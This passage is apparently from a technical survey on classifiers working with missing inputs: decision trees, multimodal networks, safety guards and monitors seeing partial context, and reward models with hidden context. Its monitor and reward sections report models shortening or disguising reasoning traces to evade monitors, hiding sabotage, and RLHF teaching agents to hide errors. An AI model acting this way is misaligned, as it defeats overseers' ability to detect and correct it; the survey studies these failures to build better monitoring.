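| x1 high, x2 low | -1 | x2 |
| x1 low, x3 high | -1 | Unreachable, since x3 is already 0 |
| x1 low, x3 low | +1 | x1 |

Losing x2 alone can therefore make the prediction wrong. For a tree with 100 features and 1,000 leaves, the method checks each leaf once, instead of checking 79 million masks for K = 5. It also works when missing values have known ranges. The prediction is certain if every leaf compatible with the observed values and the ranges gives the same label.

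Random forests and boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees. Finding the worst leaf of each tree separately and adding the results gives a valid upper bound on the loss. This bound may be too pessimistic, because different trees may reach their worst leaves under different deletions. If K = 1 and one tree fails without x1 while another fails without x2, the bound counts both failures even though only one feature can be missing.

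Finding the exact answer for many trees is NP-hard, by the same proof about K mutual friends used earlier. Each person's feature equals 1, and each pair of friends gets a small tree that computes max(x1, x2), as in the earlier example, so it outputs 1 unless both of their features are missing. Deleting K features then lowers the total score by the number of friendships among those K people.

Solvers can still find exact answers in many cases. The problem can be written as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0/1 variable for each feature indicates whether the adversary deletes it, and one for each leaf indicates whether the input reaches it. The constraints allow at most K deletions, select one leaf per tree and rule out any leaf whose conditions don't match the deletions. The solver minimises the margin, keeping track of the worst mask found so far and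 a proven lower bound on the margin. It can stop once the mask causes an error or the bound is above zero.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, survey exact methods for checking models. They point out that NP-hard problems can be tractable in practice, since better algorithms and hardware have made leading mixed-integer programming solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. They still consider scalability an important challenge, so a large boosted model with many missing features may be too hard to check exactly.

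### Networks that lose a whole input type

For neural networks that combine images, text, sound or tables, most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers remove one type of input, called a modality, and see how performance changes.

When a modality is missing at deployment, a network trained with it can do worse than one trained without it. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* reports that in 26 of 27 combinations of network and dataset, training and testing on text with images gave the best results, training and testing on text alone came second, and training on both but testing on text alone did worst. Removing the image lowered F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by an average of 4.74 points, with a range from 0.08 to 20.29. The drop tended to be larger in networks where the two modalities interact more, such as those that use cross-attention to look up information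 in one modality based on the other.

The researchers repair this after training by adjusting the weights of one layer towards those of a matching text-only network. This improved performance without images and largely preserved it on complete inputs. But the repair requires a text-only network, and a designer who knows that the image is missing could use that network instead.

Hasny, Daza and colleagues (2025), in *No Data?*, found a similar problem in models that combine heart scans with tables of patient data. When few table entries were available, existing models could do worse than models that used only the scan. Their method, RoVTL, removes random table entries during both pretraining and task-specific training. In the second stage, it draws a set of table entries for each patient and a smaller subset of it, then adds a penalty if the loss is higher with the larger set.

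Hasny and colleagues averaged the results over tests with 0% to 100% of the table available, in steps of 10%. For coronary artery disease, RoVTL had an average AUROC of 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for TIP, the main earlier method, when the pretrained parts of both networks were fixed. This lead is given as 4.6% in the paper's text, but it is 6.6 points in the table. When no entries were missing in the second stage of training, RoVTL's average fell to 77.1%. Allowing the pretrained parts to change reduced this loss to about 1.5 points. For predicting body mass index, however, training without missing entries roughly tripled the error, whether or not the pretrained parts were fixed.

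Another test removed the most important table entries first, which is harder than random deletion. A random forest ranked the entries, so every method faced the same deletions and the comparison was fair. But the entries most important to a random forest may not be the most important to RoVTL, so RoVTL's worst case could be worse than this test shows.

Dropping whole modalities during training is a simpler remedy, and *AffectVerse* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, measured its effect at different rates. Without dropout, losing a modality lowered performance by 5.12%. A dropout rate of 0.15 reduced this gap by 63% but lowered performance on complete inputs by 0.57%. A rate of 0.30 reduced the gap to 0.66% but lowered performance on complete inputs by 1.95%. If all of these figures are points on the same scale, the higher rate didn't improve on the lower one when a modality was missing.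 Performance was then 2.46 points below the original complete-input score at a rate of 0.15 and 2.61 points below it at 0.30, so the gap was smaller at the higher rate only because performance on complete inputs fell. On the same assumption, a rate of 0.15 gives better average performance than no dropout if a modality is missing in more than about 18% of cases.

Which modality is missing can affect accuracy more than how the network was trained. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), removing the sound from a video dataset reduced accuracy by 1.83 points, while removing the pictures reduced it by 40.39. Randomly dropping a modality during training helped, but a large difference remained. Averaging the two cases would hide how much more accuracy falls when the pictures are missing.

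*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks on nine medical and sensor datasets. On seven of them, losing whole channels reduced AUROC more than losing stretches of time within channels. On one heart dataset, filling gaps with a diffusion model improved predictions when part of a channel was missing but worsened them when a whole channel was missing. In the main experiments, the training data had the same kinds and rates of missing values as the test data, so the results probably understate the damage to a network trained on complete inputs.

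More elaborate methods don't always help. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), three specialised methods for missing modalities did not reliably beat a simple baseline on a clinical dataset at different rates of missing data. The researchers suggest that some methods assume conditions that don't match real deployment, such as starting from a network pretrained on complete data.

All of these results come from tests, so they provide no guarantee for an individual prediction or for masks that nobody tried. With only a few modalities, though, developers could check every allowed mask on each held-out example. The share of examples that the network misclassifies under at least one mask then gives a statistical bound on the worst-case error rate, as it does for a linear classifier. Separate accuracy figures for each mask aren't enough to calculate this share. If a network is right on 90% of examples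 without sound and on 90% without pictures, it could fail in at least one of these two cases on anywhere from 10% to 20% of examples.

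## Monitors and safety classifiers that see part of the context

Developers of chatbots and AI agents usually run other software alongside these systems to check their behaviour. A safety classifier, also called a guard, labels a user's request or a model's reply as safe or harmful. A monitor reads a wider record of an AI system's work, such as the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote down, and flags signs of misbehaviour. Both are classifiers, often language models themselves, and they regularly have to decide with part of their input missing.

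### Context blocks and why they go missing

What goes missing here is usually a whole block of text. These are the main context blocks:

- earlier turns of the conversation
- documents that the system retrieved
- the outputs of its tools, such as a search engine or a command line
- the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem before it answers
- the part of the response that the model hasn't written yet.

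An outage removes a block regardless of what it contains. If the service that stores tool logs fails, the monitor loses the logs of both harmless and harmful sessions.

A monitor with a length limit truncates text that is too long. Coding agents have the same problem with their own context. According to OpenAI, they have traditionally summarised their work when their context window (the text a model can take in at once) fills up, and each summary can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Truncation isn't random, because it affects long sessions most, and the lost turns can be the ones that matter. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes tests with conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the conversation as a whole can.

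The third cause is that the monitored model writes its own reasoning trace and can shorten it, whereas outside software records its tool calls. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that telling Astra its reasoning was monitored could make it shorten its trace disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the trace.

FDROP used an imaginary adversary to compute a bound. A model that tries to avoid detection is close to a real version of that adversary, because it can leave things out of its reasoning trace. But it can't delete everything. A sensible uncertainty set might allow for the model emptying its trace, an outage removing the tool log and a length limit cutting the earlier turns, while treating the user's latest message as always present.

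An unfinished response needs separate treatment because the missing tokens (words or pieces of words) are always at the end. A response of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 subsets of tokens, but a monitor that reads the response as it appears has to handle only 1,000 of them: the first token, the first two tokens, and so on up to the full response.

### The worst miss rate

As with modalities, a developer can check every mask on every test case. Five blocks have 32 possible masks, so 2,000 test cases take 64,000 runs. These runs give the exact worst case on the test set.

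There are two worst miss rates, corresponding to shared and separate masks. Suppose a developer tests 200 harmful cases, allows at most one of three blocks to be absent, and gets these results:

| Absent block | Harmful cases missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3% |
| Tool log | 24 | 12% |
| Earlier turns | 16 | 8% |
| Reasoning trace | 30 | 15% |
| Whichever is worst for each case | 48 | 24% |

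The monitor's miss rate on this test set can't exceed 15% if an outage removes the same block from every case, but it can reach 24% if the missing block varies from case to case. Calculating the 24% requires a record of which cases the monitor missed under each mask, not just the miss rate for each mask.

A low miss rate alone doesn't show that a monitor works well, because a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. The developer should therefore compare miss rates at the same false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags.

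The budgeted programs apply if the monitor scores each block separately and adds up the results. Suppose it scores each block between 0 and 1, multiplies the scores by weights of 0.6 for the trace, 0.4 for the response and 0.5 for the tool log, and flags totals of 0.7 or more. In one harmful case, the blocks contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0.45, for a total of 0.85. Without the response the total is still 0.75, but without the trace it is 0.55 and without the log 0.4, so losing either of those causes a miss. Training with K = 1 would favor weights that keep such cases above the threshold whichever block is lost. Because no block contributes less than zero, silent deletion can't raise the score. It can cause misses but not false alarms, so the developer can set K = 0 for harmless examples.

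Because of this simplicity, the monitor can't detect anything that shows only when two blocks are read together. For example, whether deleting a folder is harmless or serious may depend on whether the user approved it. Approval is also a block that lowers the score, so losing it can cause a false alarm. One of OpenAI's tests concerns whether Astra gets the user's consent before certain actions. A monitor that received only the inputs and the trace sometimes disagreed with the grader because the approval came in a later turn it didn't receive.

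### Flag, pass or undetermined

When a block is missing in use, the developer can apply the score intervals described earlier. In the example, the missing tool log could add anything from 0 to 0.5 to the visible score, and the threshold is 0.7:

| Visible score | Possible complete score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.3 | Flag |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 | Undetermined |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | Pass |

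Any visible score from 0.2 up to 0.7 is undetermined, including that of the harmful case above, which scores 0.4 without its log. With silent deletion, the system would treat 0.4 as the final score and let the case through. A system that records the log as missing can try to fetch it or hold the case for a person to review.

Sending every undetermined case to a reviewer can create too much work, although it is safe in theory. Suppose the system handles 100,000 cases a day, 2.5% of them lack a log, and 30% of those are undetermined. Reviewers would then get 750 cases a day, or about 62 hours of work at five minutes each. On a day when the log service is down, they would get 30,000 cases, or 2,500 hours of work. Nearly all of these cases will be harmless, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless cases in a row will probably start approving them without much thought.

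OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra in simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) at the second-highest severity level or above, and 13.62% at the two lower levels. If 1% of the tasks had been undetermined, reviewers would have had another 542 cases, about 16 for each of the 34 serious flags. In its internal monitoring, OpenAI ranks detected issues by priority and pages the security team only for those with the highest priority.

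Some undetermined cases are more urgent than others, because the log would have to add much less to a visible score of 0.65 than to one of 0.25 to bring it to 0.7. Estimating the probability that each complete score would reach 0.7, as Burnett and colleagues do for hard confidence, lets reviewers start with the most likely cases.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each mask. Suppose 1% of harmless cases score above 0.7 when the log is present, and 1% score above 0.45 when it is missing. Using 0.7 for both masks makes false alarms rarer when the log is missing, but causes many more misses. Using 0.45 when the log is missing gives a false-positive rate of 1% under either mask, and therefore 1% overall, however often the log is missing.

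This requires enough harmless examples for each mask. With 1,000 examples, only ten score above a threshold that flags 1% of them, so the threshold is a rough estimate. As with submodels, the developer can make the examples by deleting the log from complete records, if the cases that lack logs in deployment are otherwise like the rest.

### A missing block as evidence

They may not be. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful and the log is missing in 50% of harmful cases and 2% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 500 harmful and 1,980 benign ones have no log, so the probability of harm when the log is missing is

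500 / (500 + 1,980) ≈ 20%.

The log's absence alone raises the probability from 1% to 20%. If the log is present, the probability falls to about 0.5%. A monitor that works with log-odds can account for this by adding ln(0.50/0.02) ≈ 3.2 when the log is missing and subtracting about 0.67 when it is present. The static model with an affine intercept does this with a constant for each absent feature.

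When the log service is down, every case lacks a log, so a missing log is no longer evidence of harm. The probability of harm goes back to 1%, but the monitor keeps adding 3.2 and flags many harmless cases. If outages take up 10% of the time and the monitor has no signal of when they happen, a missing log implies a probability of harm of about 4.5%. A simple fix is for the log service to report its own status, so that the monitor can distinguish an outage from a session that has no log while the service is working.

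Changing the monitored model can cause the same kind of missingness shift. OpenAI reports that, at medium reasoning effort, Astra produces very short or empty reasoning traces notably more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so an empty trace will often be benign. With the numbers above, if a new model leaves the trace empty in 20% of benign cases instead of 2%, the probability of harm given an empty trace falls from 20% to 2.5%. A monitor calibrated on the old model would greatly overestimate this probability for the new one.

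If the monitored model learns that an empty trace attracts attention, it could fill the trace with something bland. An absent trace would then no longer be a useful signal, and the monitor would have to judge whether the trace explains what the model did.

### Judging an unfinished response

A guard that waits for the full response delays everything the user sees. A streaming guard checks the response as the model generates it and can stop the model midway, so it has to judge the response without seeing the end. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that the user may still see harmful text before the stop, and that the harmful part may come only after a checkpoint.

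The simplest streaming guard is one trained on complete responses and run again each time the response grows. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly this works. They built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, then trained guards of different sizes on 80% of it and tested them on 10%. On unfinished responses, the guards gave a verdict after every token, and a response counted as harmful once k of these verdicts were harmful, with k between 1 and 10 chosen on validation data. The researchers compared these guards with their own streaming content monitor (SCM), which they trained for unfinished text. The false-positive rates below are 100% minus the reported recall on benign responses.

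| Guard | Response | Harmful responses caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.5 billion parameters | Complete | 94.5% | 3.2% |
| The same guard | Unfinished | 90.6% | 12.4% |
| SCM, 0.5 billion | Unfinished | 95.2% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary, 1.5 billion | Complete | 98.3% | 1.9% |
| The same guard | Unfinished | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| SCM, 1.5 billion | Unfinished | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary, 7 billion | Complete | 92.3% | 6.7% |
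| The same guard | Unfinished | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| SCM, 7 billion | Unfinished | 97.2% | 2.3% |

For the two larger guards, the missing text caused a great many false alarms but no misses. The decision rule probably explains a large part of this. A streaming guard makes hundreds of judgements per response and can't take back an alarm. If a guard checks a harmless response 100 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise a false alarm on 9.5% of such responses. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses the strictest version of this rule in its tests, counting a response as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point.

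Training on the right kind of incomplete input prevents most of the loss in performance, as it did for the tabular models described earlier. SCM learns from a label for every token and a label for the whole response. Its training loss also includes a penalty for classifying a response as harmful but none of its tokens as harmful. Without this penalty, the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses) fell from 97.9 to 92.5.

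SCM stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and it stopped more than 80% of these responses within the first 30% of their tokens. Raising k makes SCM stop responses less readily. Over the range tested, precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

Li and colleagues report that SCM outperforms its full-response counterpart at the largest size, 7 billion parameters. That counterpart was a weak baseline, because it did worse on complete responses than the much smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version. At 1.5 billion parameters, SCM does slightly worse than the full-response guard.

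The rates also look better than they would in use, because 44% of the responses in FineHarm are harmful. If only 1% were harmful, about a third of the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM's alarms would be correct, compared with fewer than one in twenty of the ordinary guard's alarms on unfinished text.

FineHarm also gives a rough idea of how well the conversation alone predicts whether a response is harmful. In the dataset, 98.8% of harmful responses answered a harmful prompt, but so did 37.5% of benign responses, since a model can refuse or give a harmless answer. A perfect detector of harmful prompts would therefore catch 98.8% of the harmful responses with a false-positive rate of 37.5%. Those figures are very close to the 7-billion-parameter guard's 98.4% and 36.8% on unfinished text. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the guard can infer the topic from the first few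 words but can't yet determine whether the model will help.

#### Two versions of Qwen3Guard

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the developers of the Qwen language models. One version reads the complete response, and the other judges each token as it arrives. To avoid false alarms, the streaming version flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. The researchers report that it scores around two F1 points lower on average than the version that reads the complete response.

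Not all of that loss comes from missing text. Both versions also classify users' prompts, which are complete in either case, so the gap on prompts shows how much the streaming design costs when nothing is missing. These are the differences in average F1, in points:

| Test sets | Model size | Gap on prompts | Gap on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6B | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| English | 4B | 0.2 | 1.9 |
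| English | 8B | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Chinese | 0.6B | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Chinese | 4B | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Chinese | 8B | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Multilingual | 0.6B | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Multilingual | 4B | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Multilingual | 8B | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The median gap is 1.4 points on prompts and 2.6 on responses, so perhaps half of the loss on responses would remain if the guard could see the end of each response. This comparison is loose because prompts and responses come from different benchmarks. The averages also use whichever of two strictness settings scored better on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic for both versions. F1 doesn't show how many harmful responses a guard catches at a fixed false-positive rate, which someone setting a threshold needs to know.

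The method for labelling individual tokens is a form of multiple imputation. Several language models continue an unsafe response from each point in it, and the full-response guard judges the completed responses. If it judges at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, that point becomes a candidate for where the harm begins. This overestimates the risk, because language models can produce harmful text from a harmless beginning. A second model therefore reads only the text up to that point, and the point counts as unsafe only if this model also judges it unsafe.

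To test how promptly the streaming guard raises an alarm, human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. The guard's first alarm came within that sentence in nearly 86% of them. On 569 samples that also contained reasoning traces, it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to the traces' informal, unstructured style.

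Streaming also saves computation. Running the full-response guard after every 32 tokens means reprocessing the response from the beginning each time. For a 1,024-token response, the guard processes 16,896 tokens in total, 16.5 times the length of the response.

### Monitors with and without the reasoning trace

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol as a monitor of Astra, varying which parts of the context the monitor saw. In one condition it saw the inputs and the reasoning trace, in another it saw the inputs, tool calls, tool results and final outputs, and in a third it saw everything. The monitor answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. OpenAI compared the monitor's answers with labels from a separate grader.

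The results are in g-mean², which is the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears (the square of their geometric mean). A score of 0.81 can mean 90% detection with 10% false positives, or 81% detection with none, so these results also don't give the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

On average across the tests, monitors with the trace did substantially better than the monitor with only the actions, and longer traces generally helped. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its trace at most trace lengths, and generally from the full record too. Most of the gap on traces came from Astra's shorter ones, which often left out or weakened the evidence. When OpenAI compared traces of similar, longer length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In one of those two, on health questions, the hint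 shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained a plausible independent reason for them.

Astra was easier than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor from its actions alone, but this is only partly good news. In one test, Astra scored better because it hid data less skilfully. In another, the difference came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says long reasoning traces confused the monitor in those cases, but the action-only monitor isn't supposed to receive traces. Either OpenAI's wording is imprecise or the traces weren't fully masked.

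The ranking reversed in a test of deliberate sabotage, where monitors with access to actions did significantly better than those with only the trace. OpenAI asked Astra to complete a normal coding task along with a hidden harmful one, then removed the harmful instruction from the record before the monitors read it. Astra almost never hid the sabotage from a monitor that read everything and was tuned to miss as little as possible. That monitor was designed with little concern for false alarms, so the result shows that the evidence was in the record, but not that a usable monitor would have found it. The production monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage its top priority.

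Whether the actions or the trace matter more depends on the kind of misbehaviour. A destructive command is visible in the actions whatever the trace contains. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, its actions look like honest mistakes, and only the trace may reveal the intention. A developer who protects only the block with the highest average value would remain vulnerable to misbehaviour that shows up in the other.

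A trace can also omit information the monitor needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), measures this with "coverage". A language model rates whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The researchers found that several leading models did well on coverage and legibility when solving hard problems. They present the measure as a complement to tests with models that are trying to evade monitoring.

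Models may be easier to monitor on hard problems, because they may need to write out their reasoning to solve them. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The range of such tasks is growing as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls monitoring an additional layer of protection and names the model's own alignment as the main safeguard.

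A trace can also be present but misleading. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk in its trace and still answered correctly. In the terms used for sensors, this is corruption, and a monitor that works when the trace is empty may still make errors when the trace is misleading.

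## Reward models that score with information missing

A reward model gives each response from an AI system a numerical score for how good it is. Developers train it on prompts with several responses, which, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, people or automated judges have ranked. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, response a beats response b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))),

where r is the score. Training minimises the log loss from earlier, with the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's as the margin.

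Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-n sampling, a system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to write ones that score higher.

Both uses depend only on differences between scores, so missing context is harmless if it would add the same amount to every candidate's score. Missing context matters when it would change which candidate is better, as when a technical answer suits an expert and a simple one suits a beginner.

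### What selection adds

A reward model's score determines which response the user receives, and that affects what the information hidden from the model contains. A monitor that lacks a tool log may also misjudge a case, but its verdict doesn't change what is in the log.

Suppose half of all candidates have a flaw that the reward model can detect, and 20% independently have one that it can't. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates will almost never have the detectable flaw, but it will still have the undetectable one 20% of the time.

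The result is worse when a hidden flaw improves the information the reward model receives. Suppose 5% of a coding agent's solutions pass the tests only because they contain the expected answers, and the reward model receives the test results but not the code. If these solutions outscore the others, best-of-16 sampling picks one whenever at least one appears, which happens 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise this rate further, because each update makes high-scoring shortcuts more common.

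A worst-case score helps only in some cases. In the following example, the reward is a visible part plus a hidden part that lies between -1 and 1, except that candidate C has nothing hidden:

| Candidate | Visible part | Hidden part | True total | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | -0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | -0.5 | 0.4 | -0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Scoring by the visible part picks B, which is worth 0.4. Scoring by the lowest possible total, which is the lower end of the score interval used earlier for single predictions, ranks C first, then B, then A. It therefore picks C, which is worth 0.6, even though A is worth 1.4.

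Worst-case scoring does not change the ranking of A and B, because it subtracts 1 from both scores. It can change a ranking only when candidates differ in how much information is missing, and then it favours the candidate with none missing. If a tool log is missing for all 16 candidates and could lower each score by the same amount, the worst-case ranking is the same as the ranking based on visible information.

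### Context that the model never receives

The reward model may lack information that the human raters had, or the raters may have lacked it themselves. Only the first case can be a problem of features missing at deployment, for example when raters judged whole conversations but the model scores truncated ones. In the second case, complete inputs at deployment don't help, because the model has learned from mistaken judgements. In both cases, several different rewards can fit everything that is known. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, formalize these problems.

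In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the model's input. In their example, users of a college-admissions chatbot compare responses with and without information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The users' incomes are hidden context because the reward model doesn't receive them.

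Suppose 80% of the raters have high incomes and get 1 unit more benefit from other content, while the remaining 20% get 10 units more from the grant information. On average, the grant information is better by 0.2·10 - 0.8·1 = 1.2 units. But the raters choose the other content 80% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

If the grant information were worth only 3 units more to low-income students, the other content would be better on average by 0.2 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons don't always reveal which response has the higher average benefit. Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context adds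 the same kind of independent random variation to every response.

One remedy is a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. It yields r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible input explains, and a lower r² suggests that hidden context matters more. The method was tested on a public dataset in which some raters compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the model was not told which criterion applied. One version of the method had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. A second version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because an r² of 0.53 came from mixed criteria in the first version and from harmlessness alone in the second, the measure is useful for comparing datasets, but no fixed value can serve as a warning threshold.

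The distribution also allows pessimism, by ranking responses on the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. These are the results for models trained on both kinds of data:

| Model and score | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
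| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pessimistic scoring helps here because some candidate answers have more uncertain scores than others. A rater who judges helpfulness scores a harmful answer to a jailbreak highly, while one who judges harmlessness scores it low, so its score distribution is wide. The fairest comparison is with the standard model, since both new models did worse than it when they ranked answers by average score. Compared with the standard model, the best version roughly halves the jailbreak rate but is two points less accurate.

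### Events that the raters never saw

In a 2017 experiment, raters watching a video thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem formally.

Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and forms a belief B(s' | O(s)) about what may have happened. The rater then judges by the average value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns

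G_obs(s) = sum over s' of B(s' | O(s))·G(s').

Training a policy on G_obs rewards events that look good to the rater, whatever their true value.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error -2, a hidden failure -4 because it is harder to repair, and not trying 0. Half of the attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention the software, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, and so values the log at -0.4.

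| Policy | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hide errors | 0 | 1.8 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and the rater overestimates its results by more.

The opposite failure is overjustification, where the policy gives up true value to reduce underestimation. Suppose a successful installation is worth 4 with a short log and 3 with a long one, because the rater dislikes reading long logs. The short log doesn't mention success, so a sceptical rater thinks it equally likely that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, and scores it at 2. The agent therefore learns to write the long log. Worst-case scoring creates the same incentive, since it rewards a policy for showing everything, even when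 that is wasteful.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observation, and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, at least one of these failures must occur. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any policy:

average G_obs - average G = average overestimate - average underestimate.

The trained policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side must also be larger, so overestimates have grown or underestimates have shrunk.

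### When the reward can be identified

Knowing exactly what raters believe doesn't always solve the problem. In the installation example, a success produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, the comparisons determine only the average of their values, which is 4. Values of 10 for a success with error-hiding switched on and -2 for one with it off fit the data as well as 4 for both, but training on them would teach the agent to hide errors.

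A change to G is undetectable if its average under the rater's beliefs is zero for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ, as the set of undetectable changes that could come from a reward on individual states. B is the matrix of beliefs, and Γ adds up the rewards along a sequence of states. Comparisons determine G, up to a constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero. In that case, small errors in the assumed beliefs also cause only small errors in G.

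Training that takes the rater's beliefs into account found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while standard RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the reward was still ambiguous there. The simulated rater's beliefs were also known exactly, which is unrealistic when people judge a complicated task.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe raters' beliefs more simply, in terms of features such as whether an answer is correct. Suppose raters value correctness and clear writing, but believe every clear answer is correct and every unclear one is wrong. Their choices then depend only on the combined value of the two features, so a reward of 3 for correctness and 1 for clarity can't be distinguished from 1 for correctness and 3 for clarity. Adding clear answers that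 raters can recognise as wrong would make it possible to tell the two apart. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs span all the feature combinations that can occur. They suggest using large AI models to represent these beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a minimax choice over the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback, when ambiguity remains. The loss for a chosen policy is its regret, the difference in value between the best policy and the chosen one. In the three-candidate example, the largest possible regret is 2.3 for A, 1.7 for B and 1.3 for C, so this rule also picks C.

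Regret is less biased towards fully seen candidates. If C were worth 0 instead of 0.6, it would still have the highest worst-case total, but its largest regret would be 1.9 and the regret rule would pick B. Lazzati and Metelli point out that even the smallest worst-case loss may be too large to accept. The developer then needs more feedback or must settle for a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm covers only the narrower problem of estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

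*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a reward model that receives only the current observation. Such a model can't distinguish two histories that lead to the same observation, even if they should get different rewards. Estimating the hidden state from the history can separate them, but errors in that estimate cause errors in the learned reward.

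### Giving reward models more or less context

Much of the work since 2025 measures how a reward model's accuracy changes with its input. In Ghate, Liu and colleagues' *EVALUESTEER* (2025), models choose which of two responses suits a user with given values and style preferences. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no information about the user to about 75% with a full profile, which included some 200 statements of the user's values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given those statements. The gap between the last two figures still shows that a model can fail to pick out the information it needs from a full profile.

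In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that giving reward models records of a user's earlier questions lowered accuracy, probably because standard reward models never see such records in training. Without the records, the best model reached 75.94% on its best topic. When a separate model first turned the records into a list of what the user wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without them.

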